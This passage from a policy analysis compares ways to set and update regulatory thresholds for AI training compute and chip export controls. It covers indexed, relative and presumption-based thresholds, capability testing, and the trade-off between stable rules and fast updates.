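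The choice of formula is harder for training compute. If legislators had indexed a threshold of 10^26 operations to the total computing power used for AI, which Kumar and Manning assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year, the threshold would be 6.9 × 10^27 after three years. If they had instead divided it by three each year to account for better training methods, it would be 3.7 × 10^24, more than 1,800 times lower. Legislators would have to decide whether the rule should track the largest developers, as the first formula does, or a fixed capability, as the second does.

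#### Relative thresholds

CoCom, the Western export control group of the Cold War, based its computer limits on its estimate of what the Soviet Union could already build. There was little point in withholding what the Soviets could make themselves, but exporters couldn't check the intelligence behind the limits. Evans adds that new computer designs repeatedly got around CoCom's wording in the 1980s.

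A threshold set relative to the leading products, such as China's proposed top-ten test, keeps the number of covered items fairly steady, but a company's duties can change when competitors release new products. Relative thresholds also stop covering a dangerous model once enough better ones exist, even though that model is no less dangerous. They therefore suit reporting rules aimed at the leading developers better than they suit controls meant to keep a particular capability from certain buyers.

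#### Rebuttable presumptions

Under a rebuttable presumption, a product is classified by a numerical threshold unless the company shows evidence that it is an exception. The EU AI Act takes this approach to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and BIS does something similar for chips from outside factories. Regulators can then exclude products that the threshold wrongly covers, one at a time, without changing the rule.

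A rebuttable presumption doesn't help when a definition leaves out products it should cover, because no company will volunteer evidence that its own uncontrolled product should be included. Officials need a separate power to add products, such as the Commission's power of designation. Presumptions also favour companies that can pay for lawyers and tests, and the grounds for an exception can become a loophole. BIS narrowed its exceptions for factories in November 2026, less than two years after introducing the presumption.

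#### A numeric filter followed by a capability evaluation

Officials can use a measure that is easy to apply to select products and a more accurate one to decide how to regulate them. For AI models, this would build on Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, with test results determining the developer's duties.

Using a first threshold to select models for testing helps only if the threshold is low enough to include efficient models, and a lower threshold means more tests. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that about 48 new models will exceed the EU's current threshold in 2028. If each evaluation took one team a month, testing them all would take four teams a full year. Developers would also be less certain of their duties until they had the test results.

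The EU has parts of this system. Providers above the threshold must evaluate their models, and the AI Office can run its own tests, but passing a test does not automatically end a provider's duties. President Trump's June 2026 order uses a test of cyber ability without a compute filter.

### Stability and speed

Industry argues for stable definitions because a chip usually takes several years to design. A company that knows the limits can design a legal product, sign contracts and arrange manufacturing. If officials then change the limits, the company may be left with stock it can't sell, as Nvidia was with the H20. Foreign customers may also avoid American suppliers if a government letter can stop deliveries at any time. A stable but slightly inaccurate rule can therefore cost less overall than one that officials keep correcting.

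The security argument for updating definitions quickly is that a government can't recall a chip or a set of model weights once it has left the country. Advance notice of a change also gives buyers time to stockpile. Allen and Goldston report that DeepSeek trained one of its 2024 models on A100s that it had reportedly bought before the October 2022 controls, and its R1 model on H800s, which remained legal to export until October 2023. They argue that the multilateral system is "neither sufficiently flexible nor fast" for controls of this kind.

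The H800 is strong evidence against leaving a known gap open for a year, but weaker evidence for changing limits constantly, because officials could have avoided much of the problem with a better first definition. Updating limits quickly also achieves less when other supplier countries don't adopt similar ones. After the 2022 chip controls, an American official told Reuters that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join.

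Governments can make updates more predictable for exporters by keeping the method of measurement stable and changing only the limit, on dates they announce in advance. An exporter could then calculate the total processing performance (TPP) of each planned chip once and see how close it was to the limit. Officials would still need emergency powers for the occasional product the formula doesn't cover. They could make using those powers less disruptive by publishing their reasons and applying the same restriction to competitors' equivalent products.

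How much notice to give depends on the direction of the change and the type of rule. Notice of a tighter export limit gives buyers a reason to stockpile before it takes effect, so a short notice period or none is easier to justify. Notice of a looser limit delays some sales but doesn't encourage stockpiling. A reporting threshold can change every year with several months' notice, because developers newly covered by the rule have to prepare documents but don't lose sales.
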